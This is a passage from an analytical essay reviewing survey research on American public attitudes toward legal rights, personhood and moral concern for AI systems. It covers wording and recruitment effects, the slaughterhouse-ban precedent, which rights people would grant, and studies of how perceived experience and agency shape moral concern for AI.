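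Voters may not have read the option so literally. Mike Noble, the founder of the polling company, told The Center Square that the result concerned AIs that would "basically be considered humans". If voters also took "personhood" to mean being human, the word could have put off people who would have accepted a narrow right. This is conjecture, and the supplement's result on respecting personhood counts slightly against it, although that statement didn't include the word "legal" and was about a system that could suffer.

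### Voters, adults and three years

The difference between registered voters and all adults can explain very little of the gap between 11% and 32% support. If three in ten adults were unregistered and 11% of registered voters supported legal rights for AI, about 81% of unregistered adults would have to support them for overall support to reach 32%. Nothing in the poll makes that plausible, since even the most favourable demographic group in The Center Square's article reached only 24%.

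Opinion may have changed in the three years between the surveys, when people heard a great deal about AI. But support for legal rights barely moved between the first two AIMS waves, and a fall of more than 20 points would not fit that pattern. A smaller fall is quite possible, and the published AIMS results cannot rule it out because they end in 2024.

### Ipsos and Prolific

The surveys also recruited respondents differently. The AIMS sample came from online panels. According to the Washington Examiner's *Franklin News Foundation launches The Center Square Voters’ Voice Poll*, that poll drew 70% of its first sample from an opt-in panel and 30% from people invited by text message to answer online.

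No study described here has compared those two methods on AI rights, but Pauketat and colleagues made a similar comparison. In 2024 they gave the AIMS questionnaire to their usual Ipsos sample and to 1,510 US adults recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. The answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. With samples this large, even small differences are statistically significant, so the averages are more informative. The table gives the unweighted results for the six indices introduced in the previous section.

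| Index | Ipsos | Prolific | Share of the gap that demographics explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral concern | 2.94 | 2.51 | 4.3% |
| Treatment | 3.98 | 3.79 | −120.1% |
| Activism | 3.81 | 3.58 | −110.6% |
| Caution | 4.82 | 4.51 | 7.6% |
| Perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 | −40.1% |
| Mind perception | 45.61 | 40.62 | −44.4% |

The people on Prolific were more educated, more liberal, less religious and poorer than those in the Ipsos sample. They were also more likely to have had a conversation with a robot or AI (64% compared with 29%). One might expect these differences to explain why the two groups answered differently.

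To check, the researchers used Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, which estimates how characteristics such as age, politics and exposure to AI are related to the answers, then calculates how much the samples' answers should differ because of their different mixes of people. For moral concern, the mix accounts for only 4.3% of the gap, or about 0.02 of the 0.43 points. The other 95.7% comes from something outside the model.

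A negative percentage means that the mix of people in the samples should have produced the opposite result. On activism, the index that includes legal rights, Prolific users should have scored about 0.25 points higher than the Ipsos sample, because people like them tend to be more favourable to AI, but they scored 0.23 points lower. Reweighting a Prolific sample by these characteristics would move its activism average further from the Ipsos result, and the researchers conclude that such adjustments could not easily make Prolific data a substitute for their national sample.

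It is unclear why the Ipsos respondents scored higher on all six indices. They may have been readier to give high answers to anything, since the indices include moral concern for AIs and the perceived threat from them, which do not obviously go together. A stronger tendency to agree or less careful reading would produce that pattern, while age or income would not explain it. More of the Ipsos sample also said that some existing AI is sentient (17% against 11%), but fewer said that AI sentience is possible (35% against 41%), so a general habit of saying yes cannot be the whole explanation.

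If careless answering is part of the explanation, the Prolific answers could be closer to what people think, even though the Ipsos sample is more representative of the country. A sample can match the census on every characteristic and still include many people who click through the questions without much thought.

Recruitment probably has a modest effect on support for legal rights. Based on the published standard errors, the gap between the samples was nearly half a standard deviation on moral concern but only about a sixth on activism. The smaller gap would shift agreement by five or six points on a statement that about a third of people support. Support for the sentience ban differed somewhat more, at 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% on Prolific. Recruitment could therefore explain part of the gap between AIMS and the 2026 poll, but there is no way to tell whether combining a panel with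 text messages would raise or lower support.

### The slaughterhouse precedent

The Sentience Institute had obtained a surprising result with agree-disagree statements before. In 2017 it surveyed 1,094 US adults about animal farming, and 47% of those with an opinion, or 43% of all respondents, agreed with "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, a 2022 study by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, points out that this result fits badly with other evidence about Americans. Only about 1% appear to be vegetarian, and in the same 2017 survey, 97% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it.

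Norwood and Murray, researchers at Oklahoma State University who thought the result "seemed outrageous", repeated the question in 2018 and also found 47% in favour. They then asked the supporters whether they had known that livestock are killed in slaughterhouses and that without slaughterhouses they could not eat meat. More than a quarter said no, and removing them left 34% in favour. Rethink Priorities notes that this figure is probably still too high, because it is embarrassing to admit that you misunderstood a question you have just answered.

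The replication showed that the same question would get the same answer, but not whether people wanted the ban, since any bias in the wording would have affected both surveys. So in 2022 Rethink Priorities changed the question. Respondents read that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal. They also read a short definition of a slaughterhouse and an argument from each side. Supporters said that killing animals is wrong, and opponents said that people have a right to eat meat and that existing practices are humane. Respondents could support the proposal, oppose it or say they didn't know, and some also had to explain their answer.

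| Survey | Question | Support among all respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentience Institute, 2017 | Agree or disagree | 43% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Arguments from both sides | 20.4% (95% interval 11.0–34.7%) |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Arguments, and respondents explain their answer | 7.9% (4.3–14.0%) |
| Rethink Priorities, August and September 2022 | Arguments, and respondents explain their answer | 15.7% (13.0–18.8%) |

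The July survey had only 350 people in each group, and their wide intervals overlap, so it is unclear whether having to explain an answer reduced support any further. The later survey, with 2,698 people, gives the most precise estimate. It also contained many questions about rodent poisons and animals, which may have made respondents more sympathetic to the ban.

Support was therefore less than half as high with the new question. This is good evidence that agreement with a bold statement can greatly exaggerate support for the policy, but it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to acquiescence, because Rethink Priorities changed the format, added a definition and supplied arguments all at once. It also recruited through Prolific, while the Sentience Institute worked with Ipsos. If the panels differ on slaughterhouses as much as they do on sentient AI, recruitment might explain nine points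 of the 27-point drop from 43% to 15.7%. It might also explain none of it, since Prolific users are more often vegetarian and should have been more likely to support the ban.

Reversing the statement is a cleaner way to measure acquiescence. The Sentience Institute has done this in its food survey. According to Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026), the survey includes both "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" and "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses". If 45% of respondents agreed with one and 65% with the other, at least 10% agreed with both, and their answers wouldn't show what they think about slaughterhouses. The 2023 AI supplement has a pair of opposing statements about government regulation, but none about legal rights.

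The lower figures for slaughterhouses may not reflect true support either, because the result depends on which arguments people read. A stronger case for the animals might have persuaded more of them. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city. Rethink Priorities cautions that the campaigners reportedly just did not want one nearby, so the vote is weak evidence of support for a national ban on animal welfare grounds. The vote does show that the reasons given for a ban and the area it covers can matter as much as the format.

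If support for AI rights fell in the same proportion under similar treatment, the 23% of all respondents who favoured legal rights for AIs in general would fall to 8–11%. That is close to the 2026 poll's result, though this may be a coincidence. Americans have eaten meat all their lives and know what they would give up under a slaughterhouse ban once someone spells it out. Few have any idea what they would give up if an AI had a legal right, so the arguments they hear could change their views a lot in either direction.

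## Which protections and rights people would grant

"Legal rights" can mean anything from protection against torture to the right to vote, and public support varies among them. In the AIMS survey, far more people wanted to protect sentient AIs from cruelty than to grant them legal rights. Other researchers have asked about specific rights separately and generally found the most support for protection against cruelty, less for standing in court and personhood, and very little for civil and political rights, though several rights do not fit this order.

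### Cruelty, contracts and the off switch

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) asked 1,270 US users of Mechanical Turk about eleven rights that AIs and robots might hold in future. Scholars had proposed some of these for machines, and companies or other non-humans already hold others. Participants rated a statement about each right on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Each participant then read one of four short messages about legal personhood and rated another eleven statements. The table combines the results for all four messages.

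| Right | Average before the message | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
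| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

(The paper prints the first score for contracts without its minus sign, but describes participants as mostly opposed.)

Only protection from cruelty had a positive average, and at 0.17 it was much closer to neutral than to "somewhat agree" (1). Support may have been so much weaker than in AIMS because the statements did not describe the machines as able to feel anything. The order of the other rights is harder to explain. Participants objected less to freedom of speech than to contracts or assets, although it is a classic civil right. Lima and colleagues point out that Americans strongly support free speech in general. The rights at the bottom may also have seemed more restrictive for owners, since the owner of a robot with a right to life could not switch it off.

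The researchers also randomly varied the wording, and participants were about 0.4 standard deviations less favourable to protection from cruelty when the statement called it a "right". Many people apparently object to cruelty without wanting the machine to hold a right against it, which is roughly how the law treats farm animals. But "the right to receive payment" did slightly better than other wordings about pay. Support for letting robots enter contracts was almost half a standard deviation higher with the wording "Valid contracts can have robots as parties", perhaps because it sounds like a legal fact rather than a demand.

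Mechanical Turk users are not typical Americans, and almost half of this sample described themselves as liberal. Lima and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 164 people who matched the US population on gender, age and region. This group ranked the rights in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 before the messages (1 would mean an identical order). The order is probably not peculiar to Mechanical Turk, but 164 people are too few to show reliably how much support each right has.

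### Charging a robot and letting it vote

For *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2021) asked 200 Americans, also on Mechanical Turk, about twenty rights for robots. They adapted most of these from declarations of human and animal rights. The human right to food became access to energy, for example, and the right to health became "updates and maintenance". Participants rated each right from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour).

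A factor analysis sorted most of the rights into two groups. The first, "computing rights", covers energy, updates, developing new abilities, processing data and freedom from abuse, and it averaged 5.11. The second, "sociopolitical rights", includes voting, holding office, owning property, fair wages and not being permanently terminated, and it averaged 3.43, below the midpoint of 4. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022) added 97 people from the European Union and 142 from Asia to the sample and reported almost the same averages, 5.02 and 3.47. About 80% of this larger sample agreed that robots should have updates and energy, process the data they collect, and not suffer abuse.

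Both the participants keenest on robot rights and the most sceptical rated computing rights higher than sociopolitical rights. On average, the 99 keenest gave computing rights 6.21 and sociopolitical rights 5.31, while the 93 most sceptical gave them 3.32 and 1.84.

Oddly, protection from abuse belongs in the same group as charging and software updates. De Graaf and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought of abuse as damage to someone's property. They also warn that people may have read computing rights as a list of what a robot needs to work. Someone who agrees that a robot should have access to energy may only mean that the robot is useless to its owner without power. Strong support for computing rights is therefore weak evidence that people want to give robots anything for the robots' own sake. The same doubt applies to support for protection from cruelty.

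The researchers also asked which reasons for granting rights were convincing. Participants preferred "compassion" reasons, such as a robot's ability to feel pain, have a conscience or love people. These averaged 4.76 in the American sample, while reasons such as using language, learning and looking human averaged 3.64. But the same participants doubted that robots would ever have feelings. They rated robots' future emotional capacities at 2.49 on average, compared with 5.86 for the ability to interact with the world.

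### Protection and legal status

A low rating for AI is easier to interpret when respondents rate other groups on the same scale. For *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) surveyed 1,061 US adults from Prolific's "representative sample". They defined sentient AI as capable of feeling pleasure and pain, and told respondents to assume that such AI exists. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much the legal system should protect the welfare of nine groups. They then said which groups include at least some "persons", and which should have standing (the right to bring a lawsuit) in at least some cases. The last two columns give the percentage of all respondents who accepted or leaned towards each claim.

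| Group | Desired protection | Includes some persons | Should have standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans in the country | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Non-human animals | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Humans born in the next 100 years | 70.0 | 64.1% | 43.8% |
| Humans outside the country | 67.8 | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| Unions | 67.7 | 74.6% | 82.2% |
| Humans living more than 100 years from now | 63.0 | 61.8% | 41.4% |
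| Sentient AI | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

Sentient AI came last on personhood and standing, and only corporations had a lower score for desired protection. Respondents thought AI currently gets very little protection (23.8 on the same scale) and on average wanted about twice as much (50.0). They thought corporations get 79.7 and should get far less. The doubling for AI may mean little, however, because 50.0 is the exact middle of the scale, where people with no firm view are likely to put a slider.

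The amount of protection respondents wanted for a group was a poor predictor of the legal status they would grant it. They wanted much more protection for animals than for corporations, but were more willing to let corporations sue. The MIT Press Reader's *2020*, an essay on robot rights, describes a similar disagreement among legal theorists: "will theory" reserves rights for those who can claim them themselves, while "interest theory" allows rights for beings that cannot. Respondents' views on protection look closer to interest theory, but their views on standing look closer to will theory, since unions and corporations can instruct lawyers and animals and unborn generations cannot. Neither theory easily explains the low scores for sentient AI, which has interests by definition and could presumably speak for itself. Martínez and Winter conclude that most people do not think the capacity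 for pleasure and pain is enough for legal status.

Lawyers may be even less willing than the public to count AI systems as persons. Martínez and Winter cite a survey by Martínez and Tobia of more than 500 professors at leading US law schools, in which just over 6% counted at least some "artificially intelligent beings" as persons. When the public was asked nearly the same question, the figure was 33.4%. The professors' question left out the word "sentient", which probably lowered support, as in the AIMS surveys, but is unlikely to explain the whole 27-point gap. Martínez and Winter think that lawyers and the public understand "person" differently, because the two surveys also gave very different results for other groups.

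The views of lawyers and the public look more alike on standing. In another survey of 500 law professors across the English-speaking world, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving sentient AI standing, close to the 34.9% of the public who favoured it. But the professors were interpreting existing law, while the public was saying what the law should be.

### AI researchers and the public

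*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, compares the public with AI researchers, using a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults on Prolific and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, but the invitation did not reveal the topic, so the participants were probably not unusually interested in it. The questions about rights and duties concerned an AI that respondents were confident had subjective experience.

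In both groups, more people agreed than disagreed that such an AI deserves respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy, computing rights, and civil and political rights such as free expression, citizenship and voting. Among the public, 49% supported computing rights, compared with 35% of researchers. That difference was only just statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

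The low support for computing rights is surprising, because about 80% of de Graaf and colleagues' larger sample approved of several of them. The surveys used different samples and were three or four years apart, but the assumption that the AI has subjective experience may also have changed how people understood the rights. Charging an ordinary robot keeps it useful to its owner, but if an AI with experiences has a right to energy, someone may have to keep it running after its owner wants to stop paying. Giving such an AI a right to "self-development" may also sound dangerous. The relative popularity of computing rights may therefore depend on whether people think of the machine as a tool.

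In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, support for protecting the welfare of AIs with subjective experience was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and close to support for protecting businesses. Martínez and Winter's respondents placed AI in nearly the same position. Both samples came from Prolific, so they are not fully independent evidence, but the questions differed and the surveys were about three years apart. Dreksler and colleagues also found both groups divided on whether society should protect the welfare of these AIs for their own sake.

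The public and the researchers disagreed more about whether anyone should build such systems. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. Support for immediate government regulation was 66% among the public and 41% among researchers. Researchers may be less worried because they know more about the technology or because their careers depend on it, and the survey data cannot distinguish these explanations. The public was also more willing than researchers to grant computing rights. As with support for a ban on sentient AI in AIMS, this is compatible with wanting to stop the development of AIs that might hold those rights.

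### How sure people want to be

Most of these answers depend on the assumption that the AI has experiences. Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident respondents would need to be of this before giving an AI at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among researchers. A quarter of the public would accept 40% or less, while another quarter wanted at least 83%.

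The medians may be less precise than they look. One of the scale's verbal labels, "moderately confident", was at 65%, so many respondents may have just chosen that label. The question also invited people to name a threshold. An alternative is to weight an AI's possible suffering by its probability, so that a 20% chance counts for a fifth as much as certain suffering. This would mean giving some consideration at any probability above zero. Few respondents seem to have reasoned this way, and most set a much higher threshold than the philosophers who argue that a realistic possibility of experience is enough to justify precautions.

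By the public's estimates, AI is well short of this 67% bar. The median respondent put the chance that some AI system had subjective experience at 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, which is still below the bar. These estimates are not strictly comparable with the bar, because someone may be fairly sure that some AI is conscious without being sure about a particular chatbot. That makes the bar even harder to reach for any one system. Persuasive evidence could change people's confidence quickly, but the median respondent in both groups saw only a 60% chance that humans would be able to tell whether an AI was conscious.

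### Why duties are more popular than rights

Strong majorities of both the public and the researchers agreed that an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions, treat others well, and behave with integrity, honesty and fairness. Far fewer supported giving it civil and political rights. Acquiescence bias cannot easily explain this gap, because it should raise agreement with both kinds of statement.

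One explanation is that people see AIs as capable of acting but not of suffering. Harris and Anthis cite studies in which people credited artificial entities with high agency but little capacity to be wronged. Participants in de Graaf and colleagues' study rated robots' future cognitive abilities (3.94) well above their emotional ones (2.49). If duties depend on the ability to choose and rights on the ability to suffer, people who see AIs this way will assign them more duties than rights. But Dreksler and colleagues told respondents to assume that the AI had experiences, defined to include pleasure and pain. That should have shrunk or closed the gap, unless many respondents did not accept the assumption.

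People may instead be protecting themselves, since an honest and accountable AI benefits humans, while one with rights can make demands on them. In the same survey, 59% of the public thought that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. This explanation works even if people fully accept that the AI can suffer. It fits the comparison with researchers less well, because the public was more worried about the danger but also more supportive of computing rights.

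It is also possible that many respondents were not thinking of duties at all. A driver who says brakes should be reliable does not mean the brakes owe her anything. Similarly, "AI should be honest" may be a demand on the company that makes it, and "held accountable" may mean that someone should switch the system off and repair it. This is consistent with Lima and colleagues' finding that participants clearly opposed letting AIs and robots "sue and be sued", although that statement combined a liability with a right, so it is unclear which part they disliked.

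A survey could test these explanations by asking about a duty that would leave some humans worse off. For example, it could ask whether an AI should be liable for an accident if that prevented the victim from suing the manufacturer. People who hold AIs responsible because they see them as agents should still say yes. Those who want to protect humans, or who only meant that the product should work properly, should mostly say no.

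The gap creates a problem for proposals that combine duties and rights in one legal status, such as the "electronic persons" that a committee of the European Parliament suggested in 2016. An AI that is liable for damage needs some way to pay for it, and some scholars have therefore proposed letting AIs own assets, so that courts can fine them as they fine companies. But holding assets was the least popular right in Lima and colleagues' survey. People may like the idea of an accountable AI but oppose letting it own the assets it would need to pay for damage. Critics of electronic personhood also warn that humans could use such an AI to avoid claims that they should pay themselves.

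Polls about a combined status are therefore hard to interpret. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people want AIs to be liable for damage and 35 want them to own property. Between 15 and 35 people must then support both. But in a poll, support for a status that combines the two could exceed 35% if some people accept AIs owning property in order to make them liable, or fall below 15% if some people dislike the word "person".

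Lawmakers could grant AI some of the rights of personhood without the others, as the law already does for companies, which can sue but cannot vote. *Should Robots Have Standing?*, the editorial of a collection on the legal status of social robots, describes a proposal to replace the strict division between persons and things with a spectrum of legal statuses. The survey results suggest that the public would accept some of these statuses much more readily than others. A ban on cruelty that gives the machine no rights would probably be the most acceptable.

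### Messages that raise support

Lima and colleagues wrote their four messages to correct what they saw as misunderstandings, especially the belief that only humans can be legal persons. Each message was a series of six to nine illustrated cards, and participants spent an average of 98 seconds on them. The table gives the average effect across all eleven rights, in standard deviations.

| Content of the message | Participants | Effect |
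| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples of non-humans that hold rights, such as companies and the Whanganui River | 306 | 0.44 |
| A direct explanation that legal persons need not be human | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars' disagreement about the requirements for personhood | 286 | 0.14 |
| Humans with limited rights, such as children today, and women and slaves in the past | 382 | 0.13 |

The examples of non-humans raised the average rating by 0.41 points on the scale from −2 to 2. The average across all rights before the messages was about −0.65, so people who read these examples probably ended at around −0.24, still opposed overall. In the combined results, no right's average went from negative to positive, although copyright came very close to neutral (−0.03) among people who read the most effective message. Of the participants who were opposed on average before reading, 16.6% were favourable afterwards.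 Some of them may have started near neutral and could have become favourable without any message.

The experiment had no group that answered twice without reading a message, so part of the change may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Lima and colleagues consider this unlikely because the change was consistently positive, but trying to please the researchers would also have produced a consistently positive change. Comparing the messages is safer because the researchers assigned them at random. The examples of non-humans raised ratings by 0.28 points more than the examples of humans did. If the examples of humans had no real effect, 0.28 is the better estimate of the most effective message's effect.

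That message had its largest effects on suing and being sued (0.60 points), entering contracts (0.58) and holding assets (0.55). Companies do all of these things, and the message specifically mentioned companies suing and making contracts. Participants seem to have learned that non-humans can hold such rights, which removed one objection to giving them to machines. None of the messages significantly changed views on cruelty. Lima and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement, but the average was only 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2. A more likely reason is that facts about companies and rivers have no bearing on whether it is wrong to hurt a robot.

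All four messages leaned towards granting rights, as the researchers acknowledge, and no participant read an argument against granting them. Participants also gave their second ratings immediately after reading. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the effect would last even a week, or whether it would last after participants heard a counterargument, such as that a robot with assets and a lawyer could sue its owner.

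## How perceived minds change moral concern

Learning that companies can be legal persons made people more willing to let robots sign contracts, but barely changed their views on cruelty to robots. Those views probably depend more on what people think a robot can feel. Psychologists call attributing mental capacities to an entity "mind perception", whether or not the entity has them. According to the best-known theory, people think a being can be wronged mainly if they think it can feel, and hold it responsible mainly if they think it can plan and act.

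### Experience and agency

The theory grew out of an online survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Visitors to their website read descriptions of 13 characters. Seven were living humans, from a seven-week-old fetus to the visitor, and the others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling. Each visitor chose a survey about a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain, and compared all 78 pairs of characters on it. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. They were not a representative sample, since their average age was 30 and nearly two thirds were women.

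The researchers averaged the comparisons to score each character on 18 capacities. They then used factor analysis to reduce the capacities to two dimensions, which they called "experience" (the capacity to feel) and "agency" (the capacity to plan and act). The table gives some of the loadings from Gray and colleagues' supplement. A loading close to 1 means that the scores for a capacity closely follow that dimension.

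| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Hunger belongs almost entirely to experience and self-control almost entirely to agency, but consciousness belongs about equally to both. So someone who calls a chatbot conscious may mean that it feels, that it thinks, or both.

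Squaring and adding the loadings published by Gray and colleagues shows that experience and agency each account for about 48% of the variation in the scores. These loadings come from the final stage of the analysis, which rotates the dimensions to separate them as clearly as possible. Gray and colleagues report 88% for experience and 8% for agency, but those percentages correspond to an early stage, at which one dimension, roughly having more or less mind, captures most of the variation.

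Ladak and colleagues describe the robot as falling between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child in perceived agency, and about level with a dead person in perceived experience.

In six further surveys, respondents gave personal judgments about the same characters. In one, they chose which of two characters it would be more painful to harm, and their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). In another, they chose which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and their answers correlated weakly with experience (0.22) and strongly with agency (0.82). These results suggest that people might blame Kismet for harming someone but would hardly think that anyone could wrong it.

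These are correlations across 13 characters, only one of which was a machine, so they are weak evidence about AI. The result also depends on the question. When visitors had to save one of two characters from destruction, their choices were related to both dimensions. People might therefore judge the torment of an AI mostly by whether it can feel, but give more weight to its plans and abilities when deciding whether to delete it.

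### Reasons for concern other than feeling

Utilitarians base moral standing on the capacity to suffer, while Kant based it on rationality. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) argue that this division reflects how ordinary people think, because ordinary people use experience and agency as two independent cues to moral standing.

*Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology* (Theriault and Young, 2014) describes studies of how perceived minds affect moral judgment. When participants judged lethal experiments on monkeys, only the monkeys' capacity for experience affected their judgments. When they judged experiments on a newly discovered alien species, they objected more if the aliens had agency, and the aliens' capacity for experience had no effect. For a single alien, agency mattered again and experience had a small effect.

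An advanced AI resembles the aliens more than the monkeys, since it would be both intelligent and unfamiliar. But participants may have assumed that any living alien can feel pain, and they would be less likely to assume this of a machine. It is also unclear why agency should matter. Theriault and Young suggest that a rational being can object to how others treat it, and that people then feel they must either change their behaviour or justify it. A chatbot can already produce such objections, but people who think it only imitates human writing have little reason to feel bound by them.

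Moral concern may also depend on whether a being is harmless. In Crimston and colleagues' study of the moral circle, villains such as murderers received the least moral concern, even though they can feel and plan as well as anyone else. If people react to dangerous machines in the same way, they could believe that an AI suffers and still care little about it.

People can also have moral concern for something they don't think has a mind. Ladak and colleagues' respondents gave a river very low scores for both experience and agency but thought it would be quite wrong to harm it. They may have been thinking of the people and animals that depend on the river, or valued it for its own sake.

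### Telling people that an AI can feel

Experiments can test the theory on AI directly by changing what people believe about a machine's mind. Sari Nijssen and colleagues varied how human a robot seemed and asked people whether they would sacrifice it to save injured humans. Radboud University's summary, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), reports that participants were less likely to sacrifice a robot presented as having its own thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions. According to *Robot saved, people take the hit*, a release from LMU Munich, which took part in the study, many participants were ready to sacrifice the humans instead.

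"Many" need not mean most, and a large majority may still have chosen the humans even if people became less willing to sacrifice the robot. The description also combined thoughts with feelings, so we can't tell from the result which of them made people less willing. A conjoint experiment, such as *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), avoids this problem.

The Sentience Institute's experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* compare autonomy and sentience, which roughly correspond to agency and experience. US adults from Prolific read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. The autonomous version could turn itself on, and once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. The sentient version had moods and took intense pleasure in a cool breeze. Comparison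 groups read that Corion lacked these capacities. Everyone then read about a workday when Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, producing four versions of Corion. Participants rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about AIs in general. Two of the measures concerned moral consideration. "Treatment" averages six items, including whether AIs deserve respect, and "fairness" averages three items on whether fairness applies to AIs. The table gives the effect of each description in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments are approximations calculated from the published test statistics.

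| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy, treatment | Sentience, treatment | Autonomy, fairness | Sentience, fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 254 | 0.44 | – | 0.33 | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | 0.24 | – | 0.26 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

All the effects were positive, but two narrowly missed statistical significance: sentience on treatment in the second experiment, and autonomy on fairness in the third. When the results are weighted by sample size, sentience had a larger effect than autonomy on both measures, but by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

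The gap looks larger in the researchers' own comparison. They estimate an average effect across all seven outcomes of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Those outcomes include how much mind people saw in Corion, and the sentience description changed that far more than it changed moral consideration. In the second experiment, the sentience description raised mind perception by 2.14 standard deviations and the treatment score by 0.24.

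Autonomy also seems to increase moral concern without sentience. In both of the larger experiments, people who read that Corion was autonomous but had no feelings gave AIs more moral consideration than people who read that it had neither capacity. This supports Sytsma and Machery's view that agency is a separate source of concern. Perceived sentience may still explain some of the effect, because the autonomy description made Corion seem slightly more sentient, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the largest experiment, people who read that Corion had both capacities did not reliably give AIs more consideration than people who read that it had only one.

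The effects on moral consideration may look small partly because the questions were not about Corion. A participant could believe that Corion has feelings and still see no reason to change her mind about chatbots and vacuum cleaners. It is perhaps more surprising that a page about one imaginary assistant changed general opinions at all. But participants answered immediately after reading, so the change may not have lasted.

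Describing AI as autonomous also made people more inclined to see it as harmful, in all three experiments that varied autonomy. The description still raised moral consideration, which suggests that perceived danger does not strongly reduce moral concern. Danger could still have limited the increase, and an assistant that reads about the weather on its own initiative is much less threatening than a murderer.

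Describing AI as autonomous did not significantly change support for banning advanced AI, while describing it as sentient raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. This fits the AIMS finding that moral consideration and caution were uncorrelated.

Laypeople also mean more by "sentience" than the AIMS definition covers. In a pilot study, 100 participants ranked capacities they associated with sentience, which included free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence as well as pain and pleasure. Some respondents asked about "sentient AI" may therefore picture a machine that is also intelligent and independent, even if they have just read a narrower definition.

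### The minds people see in existing AIs

Corion's feelings were stipulated, and people credit actual AIs with much less feeling. Ladak and colleagues compared AIs with other entities by asking each participant to rate 13 entities from a picture and a short description. Participants rated each entity from 0 to 100 on experience, agency, moral patiency and moral agency (the capacity to do right or wrong). The table shows the range among the 14 AIs, with an adult human for comparison.

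| Rating | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Agency | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.6 | 94.3 |

Participants rated the robot puppy Jennie lowest in agency of any AI but highest in experience and moral patiency. They rated Cicero, a program that negotiates with human players in the strategy game Diplomacy, highest in agency but significantly lower than Jennie in moral patiency. This fits the idea that feeling matters more than planning, but the difference could also reflect Jennie's puppy-like appearance and Cicero's lack of a body.

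A regression across all 14 AIs gives a similar result. Participants tended to rate an AI 4.3 points higher on moral patiency for every 10 points they gave it on experience, and 2 points higher for every 10 points on agency, with the other dimension held constant in each case. Together, the two dimensions explained only 18% of the variation in moral patiency among AIs. Much of the rest must come from differences between participants or from features of the machines other than their perceived minds. Some participants may also have thought it wrong to damage an expensive machine because it belongs to someone, though a supplementary analysis suggested that this did not explain the findings.

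Ladak and colleagues point out that people see both AIs and corporations as better at planning than at feeling. They suggest that as AIs advance, they may come to seem more like corporations. If so, the public might eventually find it natural for AIs to sign contracts and be sued, both of which participants in Lima and colleagues' survey opposed.

In a study published in early 2025, participants saw almost no capacity for feeling in chatbots. ChatGPT's experience rating did not differ significantly from a rock's. Replika, a companion chatbot that expresses emotions, was rated slightly higher but still far below an ant. These ratings concern chatbots from that time or earlier.

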